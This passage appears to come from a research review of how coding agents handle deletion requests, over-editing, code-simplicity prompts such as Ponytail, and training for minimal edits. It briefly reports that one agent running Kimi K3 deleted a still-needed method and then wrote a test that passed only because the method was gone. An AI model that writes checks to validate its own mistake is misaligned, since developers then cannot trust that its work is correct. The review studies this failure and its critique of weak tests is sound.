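With the ban, the change in success rate ranged from −2.5 percentage points for GLM-5.2 (133 to 128 of 200 tasks) to +2.5 for Qwen3-235B (50 to 55 of 200). Even if only five tasks changed outcome for a model, all five would change in the same direction by chance about one time in 16. If other tasks changed in both directions, as seems likely, the difference is even weaker evidence of an effect. Across all five models, 601 of 973 attempts succeeded with the plain request and 599 with the ban. These totals show no sign of a general effect, though a gain of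 a few points for one particular model is still possible.

Region pointers helped GLM-5.2 most, raising its success by 7 points over the plain request. They made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's total. Only the exact lines helped every model, by 6.5 to 31.5 points over the plain request. They also changed the kinds of failure that remained:

| Model | Incomplete deletion, plain request | Incomplete deletion, exact lines | Invalid edit, plain request | Invalid edit, exact lines |
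|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.5% | 0.6% | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% | 3.0% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.0% | 3.0% | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 26.0% |

When given the exact lines to delete, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in only six tasks to remove all the required code. But it deleted or changed too much in 33 tasks, compared with 32 under the plain request, so its success rate rose only to 80.5%.

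With the lines marked, Qwen3-235B removed all of the required code in 165 tasks, up from 91. Its invalid edits also became more common, which the researchers interpret as one failure replacing another. But among the tasks where it removed all of the required code, the share with an invalid edit fell from 45% to 32%. That share also fell for Opus 4.8, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.2, and stayed at 17% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For most of these models, marking the lines reduced both kinds of error.

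Part of that improvement may come from the instruction to preserve everything else, which is itself a minimal-edit instruction. The researchers added it at the same time as the exact lines, so its separate effect is unknown. Adding only this instruction to the plain request would make it possible to measure that effect.

### Why the ban on workarounds made so little difference

The plain request already asks for a removal, and the ban only specifies how to carry it out. The ban can therefore help only where the model would otherwise have chosen a workaround. Opus 4.8 rarely did this, adding code and keeping the target in about five of 200 tasks.

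Qwen3-235B had much more room to improve. It made this kind of error in about 50 tasks, but its successes rose by only five. If it had written workarounds only because nobody had banned them, the ban should have helped more. It may have ignored the ban, or stopped writing workarounds in some tasks but still failed to delete the right lines.

None of this shows whether a model would delete obsolete code without being asked. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoClean*, come closer to testing that. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects, put it back into newer versions, and kept the cases where it made at least one test file fail. Deleting the old code, on average 257 lines across 16 files, makes the tests pass again. On a subset of 40 tasks, they compared instructions that explicitly asked coding agents to clean up with instructions that didn't.

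When asked to clean up, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each deleted an average of about 70% of the old lines per task, and Qwen3.8-27B deleted 50%. Without the explicit request, these averages were 28.2 to 37.1 percentage points lower. Since the models could delete much more when asked, their default behavior suggests a habit of leaving old code alone.

However, asking an agent to clean up also reveals that the project has code that should be removed. Without that hint, an agent asked only to repair the project might look for a mistake in the current code, so some of the drop may reflect missing information rather than reluctance to delete. A useful control would be to tell agents that obsolete code is causing the failures without asking them to remove it.

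### Whether finding the boundary is a capability

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude from the results with the exact lines that models lack "control, not capability". Opus 4.8 succeeded in 97.7% of tasks when given the exact lines, so it can carry out a deletion. The other models also improved, although Qwen3-235B still failed more than 40% of tasks.

But deciding which lines to delete is harder than deleting them. A short script can remove marked passages from a file without any understanding of the code. In the CSV example, the model has to detect that `export_json` also uses `as_text`. In a file of 1,551 lines, it may have to trace every use of the obsolete code and check whether anything else depends on the parts it would delete.

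Deciding where a deletion ends is therefore a capability. In CanItDelete, the file should contain enough information to do this, because the researchers checked that a reader could find every boundary from it. Even Opus 4.8 failed about a fifth of the tasks, so if the requests are also clear, its ability to find the boundaries is limited. Its success when given the exact lines to delete doesn't show otherwise, because that prompt supplies the boundaries.

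"Control" would be a better description if models could identify the boundary but didn't stay within it when editing. The four prompts don't separate this from a failure to find the boundary, but researchers could test for it by asking a model to list the lines that should be deleted, then edit the file. If the list is right but the edit is wrong, the model has trouble acting on what it has worked out, whereas if both are wrong, it hasn't found the boundary.

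Some requests may also be unclear. Eight words can be too few to specify a deletion of 34 lines, and two programmers might reasonably disagree about whether to delete an unused helper. Marking the exact lines would settle such disagreements and raise the success rate even for a model with no weakness at deletion. Some of the 19 tasks that no model solved may have unclear requests. Asking programmers to do the same tasks without seeing the developers' versions would help estimate how many.

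GPT-5.6 Sol's results with the exact lines need a different explanation, because the model had the lines to delete and an instruction to preserve the rest. Its number of invalid edits hardly varied across the four prompts (32, 35, 33 and 33). The model may tend to tidy up after a deletion despite the instruction, for example by removing a function that nothing uses anymore. Or it may have trouble reproducing long files. A model that returns the whole edited file has to copy about 1,500 lines, and a change to any of them could make the edit invalid. Letting the model delete lines with an editing tool would help distinguish these explanations.

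The researchers also point out that training a small model on deletions reduced the problem, but training can teach a model a new ability as well as change its habits.

Yuan and colleagues also explicitly asked agents to clean up code in all 200 of their tasks, but even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got every test file to pass in only 23% of them. Reluctance to delete explains few of the failures. Of the 1,201 unsuccessful attempts by seven models, only 2.1% deleted nothing, and 12.4% deleted at least 90% of the old lines. These tasks are harder than those in CanItDelete because the code is spread over many files, and current code may depend on some of the older code around it.

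Telling agents which files contained the old code had mixed results. On the 40-task subset, GPT-6.1 Sol's successes rose from 6 to 11, Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4 to 5, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 8 to 7. The last two changes are too small to mean much. As with the region pointers, telling most of the models roughly where to look was not enough.

Agents can do better when they get precise information about what has become obsolete. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system at the delivery company DoorDash for removing old feature flags, which are switches that let a company turn on new code for some users. Once everyone has the new version, the company can delete the switch and the code for the old version. The system looks up a flag's current value in the company's records, has agents remove the unneeded code, and runs automatic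 checks on the result. It produced usable pull requests for 45 of 50 flags, at an average cost of $4.79 each.

This is the company's own account, and what to delete is unusually clear when a flag's value is known. The lookup establishes which branch of the code is obsolete, which is part of what models have trouble with. Telling a model exactly which code is obsolete is likely to help developers more than forbidding workarounds.

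### Deleting too much

Asking for deletion could also make a model remove code that has to stay. In CanItDelete, the ban on workarounds didn't have this effect overall. The five models made 152 invalid edits with the plain request and 153 with the ban. But all of those tasks required a deletion, and models sometimes remove working code even when they aren't asked to delete anything.

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models 212 small bug fixes and feature requests from eight C projects. They classified nine of GPT-4o's patches, six of Ministral3's and five of Qwen3-Coder's as failures because the model had deleted unrelated code. In one task, GPT-4o had to add support for escaped backslashes to a program that reads text patterns. It also deleted three branches that handled other special characters, and the project's tests failed.

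These counts are probably too low, since the researchers put each patch in only one category. In another example, GPT-4o removed three variables unrelated to the bug, but the patch also used a name that didn't exist. No GPT-4o patch for that project appears in the deletion category. Even so, patches that failed to fix the problem were far more common, with 76 from GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models are small, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

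Models can interpret a deletion request too broadly. *CodeEditor* (Li et al., 2022) describes a request to remove one unnecessary call to a Java function that checks for missing values. CodeT5, an early code model, removed every call to that function.

More recent agents make subtler mistakes of this kind. In the cleanup tasks of Yuan and colleagues, 115 of the 1,400 attempts caused a previously passing test file to fail. In 72 of these, the agent also got at least one failing test file to pass. One agent, running Kimi K3, deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote and passed a test that checked only that the method was gone. Developers therefore need tests of whatever is supposed to keep working, as well as a check for leftover code.

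Passing those tests is not enough either, as older repair systems showed. GenProg, RSRepair and AE were not language models. They tried many changes to a faulty C program and accepted any version that passed the available tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches that passed and found that most of them had the same effect as deleting a single piece of functionality:

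| System | Passing patches | Equivalent to one deletion | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

Some of the patches removed useful features, and others introduced security vulnerabilities. When the researchers added tests that exposed the incorrect GenProg patches and reran GenProg on those defects, it produced no patches.

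They also built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It could delete a line or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert an early `return`. Kali found correct patches for three defects, at least as many as any of the other systems. Some of these patches can remove functionality without deleting code. For example, a patch that only inserts an early `return` stops the code below it from running, but its share of added lines is 1.

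Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, ran a Java version of Kali on 1,918 software builds that each had one failing or crashing test. Kali found passing patches for 52 builds, but only two of those builds had a correct one. The researchers attributed 24 of the incorrect results to weak tests. In one project, Kali's patch removed the line that attached a web request's headers, and it passed because the test checked the returned status code but not the headers. In most of the other incorrect results, the test itself was wrong, passed only some of the time, or no longer ran its check after the deletion.

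These systems deleted so much because deletion was an easy way to pass the tests. Patches that keep obsolete code can also pass weak tests, so the pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model told to delete code has deleted too little or too much.

Security repairs carry a similar risk, because removing a feature can also stop an attack on it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that automatic checks can accept patches that remove features in this way. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes a model's patch for a flaw that let attackers bypass a login. The patch removed the password from the key that the program used to store login results. This stopped the demonstration attack but also broke normal authentication, as the project's own tests showed.

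Language models don't usually seem to remove functionality to get rid of a failure, the way the older repair systems often did. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), security patches written by models scored an average of 0.832 for preserving functionality but only 0.251 for fixing the vulnerability. The patches more often kept the program working and left the vulnerability in place.

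## Telling coding agents to keep code simple during longer work

In longer projects, a coding agent has to build on its own earlier code. If it copies a block instead of reusing it, it may have to make later changes in both places. An instruction to keep the code simple could improve what the agent writes at the start, or it could slow the decline in code quality as the program grows.

### Extending the agent's own program

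*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and the files it left behind, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent decides how to organize the code. It never sees the tests.

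In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The tool first has to find text in Python files, then handle JavaScript and C++, then match the structure of the code as well as its text, then apply automatic fixes, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds Python into the tool's core at the first checkpoint has to rewrite it at the second and again at the fifth.

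A program passes a checkpoint only if it passes all the tests for that checkpoint and for earlier ones. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196), and none of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. Most of the quality scores are therefore for programs that fail at least one test.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of poor quality. Erosion is the concentration of a program's complexity in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of test cases a function needs. Each function f has a mass,

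mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC its number of lines of code. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function of 64 lines with a complexity of 16, and three functions of 9 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × 8 = 128 and the small ones have 12 each, so erosion is 128/164, or 0.78. If the agent splits the large function into two of 36 lines each, with complexities of 9 and 8, erosion drops to 0 because no function is very complicated any more, even though the program is now eight lines longer.

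Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated elsewhere in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. A line that meets both conditions counts once. In a 200-line program with 40 such lines, verbosity is 0.20. If the agent then adds a 100-line feature that nobody requested, and none of the new lines meets either condition, verbosity falls to 0.13. Neither score therefore measures whether an agent built more than the specification required.

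Erosion also had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018, compared with −0.212 for the number of lines). Line count predicted the next checkpoint's cost better too (0.502, compared with 0.167 for erosion). This may be because harder problems need larger programs, but these results give no reason to prefer low erosion over a short program.

### Decline under a plain prompt

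The baseline prompt tells the agent to write a program that fully meets the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do." Under this prompt, erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard parser for command-line options with its own loop, which had a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

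This kind of copying accounts for most of the growth in verbosity. Duplication rose by 96% during the runs, while the density of the wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 Python projects on GitHub. Verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' programs and 0.19 in the GitHub projects, while erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the GitHub projects. The agents' scores also rose faster. Their verbosity rose by 0.014 per checkpoint, compared with 0.002 between sampled versions of the human projects, and their erosion rose by 0.026, compared with 0.005.

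The difference in level is large, but the rates are hard to compare. A checkpoint adds a set of features to a small program, whereas two sampled versions of an established project may differ by one small change or by years of work. No human programmers attempted the 36 problems, and the projects' developers had not been told that they only needed to meet the specification.

### Two prompts that ask for cleaner code

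The researchers tested two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The anti-slop prompt ("slop" is slang for low-quality, high-volume output) tells the agent to keep its code clean and avoid "god functions" that do everything. It also tells the agent to minimize faults such as abnormal defensive checks, variables used once, trivial wrappers, heavy nesting, long chains of conditions, and "a ton of helper methods".

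The plan-first prompt tells the agent to plan, write the simple solution, make sure it is correct, and then refactor it. It also includes all of the anti-slop prompt's rules on code style except the one against god functions, so it doesn't test planning alone.

This table gives averages over all checkpoints:

| Model and prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Passed all tests | Passed core tests | Cost per checkpoint |
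|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 60.7% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 57.1% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | 62.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4, plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 62.8% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 61.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4, plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | 63.3% | $0.83 |
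| GPT-5.5, plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 66.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | 63.3% | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5, plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | 67.3% | $1.61 |

Both prompts improved both quality scores for every model. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs with less erosion than the average human project, though still slightly more verbosity. The models could evidently write much cleaner code by these measures, so much of the difference from human code under the plain prompt was due to their default behavior. The scores improved partly because the prompts name what the scores count. The anti-slop prompt forbids god functions, which the erosion score detects, and it reduced erosion more than the plan-first prompt did for all three models.

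### Whether the prompts slow the decline

Orlanski and colleagues conclude that prompts can improve quality at the start but can't stop the decline. For the start, they report reductions of up to 62.3% in erosion and 34.8% in verbosity. (Their abstract says "up to a third" for both, which is right only for verbosity.)

The averages in the table can't be used to test the claim about decline, because an average falls whether the code starts out better or deteriorates more slowly. For evidence, the researchers plot quality over time and report an average decline of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, which they don't break down by prompt. They also report that with the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompts usually didn't stop the decline, but "cannot stop" is too strong when one of only three models improved.

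The improvement in level is also large compared with the decline. The average problem has five to six checkpoints, so a decline of 1.3 points at each step adds up to about 6 points by the end. The anti-slop prompt lowered average erosion by 22 to 28 points and average verbosity by 9 to 15. If the decline continued at the same pace, it would take roughly 17 to 22 more checkpoints to cancel the improvement in erosion, and 7 to 12 to cancel the improvement in verbosity.

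The prompt's wording is a more plausible cause of the continued decline than forgetting, since the agent received the instructions again at every checkpoint. After the first checkpoint, the anti-slop prompt includes the line "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below." An agent that follows this has little reason to tidy up its earlier code. The prompt's list of faults also omits duplicated code, the main source of growing verbosity, and its warning about helper methods may discourage the usual fix of moving repeated code into a shared function.

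The plan-first prompt is a somewhat better test because it tells the agent to refactor at every checkpoint, and the code still tended to get worse. But neither prompt mentions duplication or tells the agent to look for repeated or obsolete code before adding anything. An instruction to do that might work better.

### What the prompts cost

Cost per checkpoint rose by about 12% on average. The share of checkpoints passed fell on average by 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 points with the plan-first prompt. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.5, which passed 29 checkpoints with the plain prompt, 18 with anti-slop and 16 with plan-first.

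These counts are less informative than they look because each combination of model and prompt was run only once, and one early mistake can make every later checkpoint of the same problem fail. When the researchers ignored the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with each prompt, while GPT-5.5 still lost about 4 points. MiniMax M2.7, a much weaker model also tested with the anti-slop prompt, passed one more checkpoint with it.

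The plan-first results suggest, though, that the agents may have left out checks that mattered. All three models passed the core tests slightly more often but passed the full set of tests less often, so the losses must be in the remaining tests, which cover error handling, less obvious cases and features from earlier checkpoints. Both prompts discourage "abnormal" defensive checks, and an agent can't always know which checks the hidden tests will need. Results for each kind of test under each prompt would show whether the agents left out necessary checks.

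### Ponytail's checklist

Developers have written their own instructions of this kind. The best known is Ponytail, a skill (a file of instructions that an agent can load) that tells the agent to act like "the laziest senior dev in the room". Its core is about 100 lines of text. InfoQ's *Ponytail Agent Skill Corrects Its Own Benchmark After Contributor Challenge* reports that it appeared on June 12, 2026, and collected more than 82,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks).

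According to a June version of the Ponytail documentation, the agent should go through these questions before writing code and stop at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Does this need to exist? If not, skip it.
2. Does the language's standard library already do it?
3. Does the platform, such as the web browser, already do it?
4. Does a package that the project has installed do it?
5. Can it be one line?

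If none of these settles it, the agent should write the minimum that works. In a later version, the agent must also check whether the project already contains suitable code. The instructions exempt input validation at trust boundaries (where data arrives from outside), handling of errors that could cause data loss, security, and accessibility. These exemptions matter because a plain request for less code gives an agent no way to distinguish a useful safeguard from clutter.

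The project's favorite example is a date picker for a web page. Without Ponytail, an agent might install a library, write a component around it and add a stylesheet. With Ponytail, it uses the one built into the browser:

```html
<input type="date">
```

Ponytail is therefore a simplicity instruction, not a minimal-edit instruction.

### The claim of 80% to 94% less code

Ponytail's *Benchmark* (2026) is the source of the project's first claim. It gave Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models five small tasks, such as validating email addresses or adding up a column in a data file. Each model answered in a single reply, with no project to work in, and the benchmark counted the lines in all the code blocks of that reply. It also tested Caveman, a skill that makes a model's prose terse but leaves its code alone. These are the median totals for the five tasks over ten runs:

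| Instruction | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 518 | 693 | 256 |
| Caveman | 116 | 120 | 67 |
| Ponytail | 39 | 44 | 51 |

Ponytail's reductions range from 80% for Opus to 94% for Sonnet. But Caveman, which isn't supposed to change the code, also reduced it by 74% to 83%. So most of the lines in the baseline must have come from something other than overcomplicated solutions.

Colin Eberhardt, chief technology officer of the software company Scott Logic, found the cause when he reran the benchmark, as he describes in Scott Logic's *ponytail yagni and the problem with prompt benchmarks* (2026). Without an instruction, the model often offered several alternative solutions, and the benchmark counted all of them. An agent editing a file would normally write only one. Eberhardt added instructions to the baseline step by step, using only Haiku:

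| Instruction | Average lines per task |
|---|---|
| None | 108 |
| One example, without commentary | 16 |
| The same, plus "Follow YAGNI principles" | 10.4 |
| The same, plus "Follow YAGNI principles, and one-liner solutions" | 6.9 |
| Ponytail | 8.25 |

YAGNI ("You Ain't Gonna Need It") is a programming principle from the 1990s against building features before anyone needs them. Asking for a single example removed 92 of the roughly 100 lines that separated the baseline from Ponytail. That left 16 lines, and Ponytail's 8.25 is about half of that.

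The prompt that beat Ponytail was about 20 words long. InfoQ and Eberhardt both describe it as seven words, which counts only the words about simplicity and leaves out the request for one example without commentary. It won by little more than one line per task, on five easy tasks and one model. The test shows that a short instruction can match a long one on trivial code, but it is too small to show which is better.

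### The rebuilt benchmark

After the criticism, Ponytail's developer built a fairer test. Claude Code, running the small model Haiku 4.5, carried out 12 feature requests in an existing web project, four times each. The benchmark counted lines in the agent's final diff, so alternative solutions in its prose no longer affected the count. The developer also found and documented a fault in an earlier setup that had loaded Ponytail into the baseline runs.

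The Ponytail documentation gives these changes relative to the same agent with no added instruction:

| Instruction | Lines of code | Cost | Time | Passed safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponytail | −54% | −20% | −27% | 100% |
| YAGNI and one-liners | −33% | −21% | −30% | 95% |
| Caveman | −20% | +3% | +2% | 100% |

On these tasks, Ponytail cut considerably more code than the short prompt, the opposite of Eberhardt's result, but the short prompt saved just as much money and time. Caveman's 20% reduction is again hard to explain, because the skill leaves code alone, and it is a reason to be cautious about differences of that size.

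The 54% reduction is an average over tasks the developer chose, some of which are easy to overbuild. The date picker shrank from 404 lines to 23 and a color picker from 287 to 23, while code that was already minimal hardly changed. The two pickers don't account for the whole effect. If the 54% is an average of each task's reduction, the other ten still average a reduction of about 46%.

### JetBrains' 80 paired tasks

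An outside test found a much smaller effect. JetBrains' *Ponytail Skill for Claude Code* describes running 80 tasks with and without Ponytail, using Claude Sonnet 5. The tasks came from SkillsBench, a benchmark made up mostly of data processing, analysis and repair work. JetBrains has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells programming tools, including AI coding features, but it published its methods in detail and had not designed the tasks around Ponytail.

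With Ponytail, the median task needed 15.4% less code. In total, the agent wrote 8,756 lines with Ponytail and 10,205 without. This evidence is only suggestive, because a difference at least this strong would occur about 9% of the time if Ponytail had no effect (p = 0.088). The evidence for lower cost is stronger. The median task cost 10.3% less with Ponytail (p = 0.004), with 46 tasks costing less and 34 costing more.

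Automatic graders scored the results from 0 to 1. With Ponytail, nine tasks scored lower, six higher and 65 the same. This rules out only a large loss of quality. JetBrains estimates that it would need several hundred pairs to reliably detect a five-point change in the pass rate.

In the company's trial run on ten tasks, Ponytail appeared to cut code by only 3% and raise costs by 9.6%, and the average score fell from 0.51 to 0.31. None of these results held up over the full 80 tasks. Ponytail's own benchmark could be misleading for the same reason, since it has only 12 tasks, even with four runs of each.

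With Ponytail, the agent wrote 31% less code on the tasks where the plain agent wrote most, and the typical reduction was zero where the plain agent wrote least. This fits the idea that a simplicity instruction helps only when there is something to leave out. But JetBrains chose the cutoffs for these groups after seeing the data, and the grouping exaggerates the pattern. A task can land in the top group because the plain agent happened to write an unusually long program. A second run would then probably be shorter even without Ponytail.

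The 15% and 54% figures don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different models, tasks, averaging methods and definitions of a line. Developers who ask for new interface features may see savings closer to Ponytail's 54%, while 15% is a better guess for general data work.

### Losing error handling

Press accounts of the rebuilt benchmark repeat a warning about prompts that ask only for brevity. InfoQ writes that a prompt to "write one-liners" drops a safety guard that Ponytail keeps. The Ponytail documentation reports that the short prompt dropped one guard and scored 95% on the safety tests, while the other instructions and the plain agent scored 100%. One missing guard could be due to chance, and the people who ran the test maintain Ponytail. The result is a reason to check for missing safeguards, but it doesn't prove that short prompts generally remove them.

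Later results for Ponytail are better, but they come from the same developer. *@dietrichgebert/ponytail* (dietrichgebert, 2026) reports that version 5 passed all 30 runs of six security tasks, which covered risks such as forged login tokens and malformed data. Thirty passes in 30 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. JetBrains' trial doesn't show whether the agent kept validation or security checks, because its graders checked only whether it completed the task.

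A smaller independent comparison, *Does writing less code cost you quality?*, found less favorable results when it tested Ponytail with Claude Opus 4.8 on 12 programming tasks. Two judges scored each program's versions with and without Ponytail from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which. Ponytail halved the code, but its programs scored about one point lower overall. They were almost as readable as the longer ones, and lost the most points on robustness and readiness for production. The loss was greatest on data and command-line tools, where Ponytail's versions missed edge cases, and smallest on web interfaces, where Ponytail also cut the most code.

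Judges may see extra checks as a sign of quality even when a program doesn't need them, so part of the one-point gap could reflect the judges' preferences. The missed edge cases are more concrete, and they suggest that an agent can omit necessary handling even when its instructions exempt validation and error handling from cuts. Even with a checklist of the kinds of code to keep, the agent has to recognize which inputs can cause errors in a particular program.

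Differences between the tasks also help explain the conflicting results. A browser's date picker has years of error handling built in, so replacing 400 lines of code with it can make a page both simpler and more reliable. A script that reads a data file has no such replacement, and an agent may shorten it by assuming that every row is valid. Developers who use a simplicity instruction for scripts like this should test the resulting code with empty, missing and malformed inputs.

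### Whether agents follow a standing file

Many developers put their preferences in an instruction file that applies to every task in a project, instead of repeating them in each request. This works only if the agent loads the file. JetBrains first installed Ponytail as an optional skill that Claude Code could choose to use. Although its description covered any coding task, Claude Code used it in none of ten sessions.

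For the 80 paired tasks, JetBrains therefore inserted the instructions into the agent's context automatically, as Ponytail's own plugin does. It then confirmed that the instructions had reached the agent in every Ponytail run and in none of the others. Without such a check, a researcher could conclude that an instruction doesn't work when the agent never read it.

Agents don't follow every part of a file they have read, either. With Ponytail, the agent followed the file's main aim and wrote less code. But Ponytail also had a smaller rule, to mark each deliberate shortcut with a comment explaining its limits, and the agent did this once in 80 runs. The true compliance rate may be higher, because the rule applied only when the agent took such a shortcut, and JetBrains doesn't report how often that was.

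The effect of the instructions also depends on the model. According to the notes to Ponytail's first benchmark, small models running on a developer's own computer don't reliably work through the checklist. Ponytail's later documentation says the instructions can raise costs with GPT-5.5 because the model uses more tokens deliberating over each question.

### Less new code is not the same as removing old code

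Most of these trials measured how much code the agents wrote, not how much they removed:

| Trial | What it counted | Treatment of removed lines |
|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | Erosion and verbosity of the whole program | Can improve the scores, but not counted separately |
| Ponytail's first benchmark | Lines in the model's reply | No existing code to remove |
| Ponytail's rebuilt benchmark | Lines added in the diff | Ignored |
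| The 80 paired tasks | Every line the agent wrote, including later rewrites | Ignored |
| The 12 judged tasks | Lines of code written for each task | Not counted separately |

Counting only added lines can fail to distinguish cleaning up from doing nothing. In the `load` example, an agent that deletes the obsolete branch and an agent that leaves the file unchanged both add no lines. A 54% reduction in added lines is therefore good evidence that the agents built less, but it doesn't show whether they left obsolete code in place.

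Ponytail's checklist mainly covers what to do before writing new code. The June version also had separate commands that reviewed a diff or a whole project for overengineering and listed what to delete. These commands are closer to a deletion instruction, but none of the trials tested them. Only one task in the judged comparison was purely about restructuring code, and the agent arrived at the same one-line answer with and without Ponytail.

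SlopCodeBench comes closest to measuring whether agents remove code, because deleting duplicated code lowers its verbosity measure. The share of lines that agents changed fell from 97.4% early in a problem to 29.5% late in it, but some of that drop is inevitable as programs grow, and the figure doesn't separate additions from deletions. A further test could prompt agents to remove duplicated and obsolete code before adding features, then count additions and deletions separately at each checkpoint. This would show whether agents can keep a growing program simple or only start with a simpler one.

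## Training and automatic trimming as a check on the prompt results

Training, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights, so it gives researchers another way to test whether a model over-edits out of habit or because it can't make small, correct edits. If the cause is habit, a little training that rewards small edits should change the model's behavior without harming its other skills. If the model lacks the ability, it should need much more training, and after only a little, its small edits should often fail.

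This argument is limited because training can change a habit and teach a new skill at the same time, and nobody has established how much training counts as "a little". A few thousand examples may be enough to teach a simple skill. Training can also fail because a habit is hard to remove or the method is poor. The clearest evidence of a habit is a large drop in edit size with almost no change in the pass rate, since that gives little sign that the model got better at repairing code.

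### Training a model to make smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on 4,141 Python programs with one to ten injected faults each. They tested it on 400 programs, first with the fault types from training and then with 20 new types, such as swapping `min` and `max` or `break` and `continue`. A model that had learned only to reverse familiar faults would do badly on the new ones.

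They compared four training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given answer, here the reference fix. In a variant, it learns from its own passing repairs, using the three out of eight attempts that came closest to the reference. Preference optimization teaches it to favor the closest of those repairs over the most distant one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 repairs of each program and receives a reward for each:

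r = 0.1 − e if the repair passes the tests

r = −0.2 if it fails

Here e is the excess edit distance. A passing repair as small as the reference fix gets a reward of 0.1. If the model changes 29 unneeded tokens in a 110-token function, e is 0.26 and the reward is −0.16, only slightly higher than the reward for a failed repair. When e is above 0.3, a passing repair gets a lower reward than a failed one. Training favors repairs that score above the average for the same program, so it pushes the model toward smaller edits even when all 16 repairs of that program pass.

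| Training method | Pass@1, familiar faults | Pass@1, new faults | Excess, new faults | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimization | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Before training, the model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench, which measures general coding skill. Only reinforcement learning preserved that skill. Supervised fine-tuning nearly halved the score, and the model failed more than half of the tasks with faults it hadn't seen in training, probably because it had learned to undo particular faults. Someone who tried only supervised fine-tuning might have concluded that a model can't learn to make small edits without losing skill.

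The table has no untrained model for comparison on the repair tasks, but a second experiment does. It used programs with one fault each in both training and testing. Reinforcement learning reduced average excess from 0.089 to 0.024 and reduced added cognitive complexity from 0.425 to 0.113, while Pass@1 rose only slightly, from 74.5% to 75.3%. We would expect this pattern if excess editing were a habit. The training also took fairly little compute, since 100 steps ran in about three hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

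The researchers then repeated the training with adapters, which are small sets of added weights that a model learns while its original weights stay fixed. The largest adapter almost matched full training, with an excess of 0.051 and a Pass@1 of 79.7% on new faults. The smallest had an excess of 0.166 and a Pass@1 of 73.8%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is a "stylistic preference" and not a new coding skill. The result supports them, but a small adapter can learn skills too. Pass@1 was about 80% with the larger adapters, so they may also have improved the model's repairs.

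When trained with a reward for correctness alone, the model ended with an excess of 0.189 and a Pass@1 of 73.5% on new faults. A reward based only on edit size still gave a Pass@1 of 77.5%, because every fault in this dataset has a small fix.

The smaller edits did carry over to real bugs in another language. The researchers tested the trained models on single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects:

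| Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Excess before | Excess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.4% | 7.0% | 0.114 | 0.060 |
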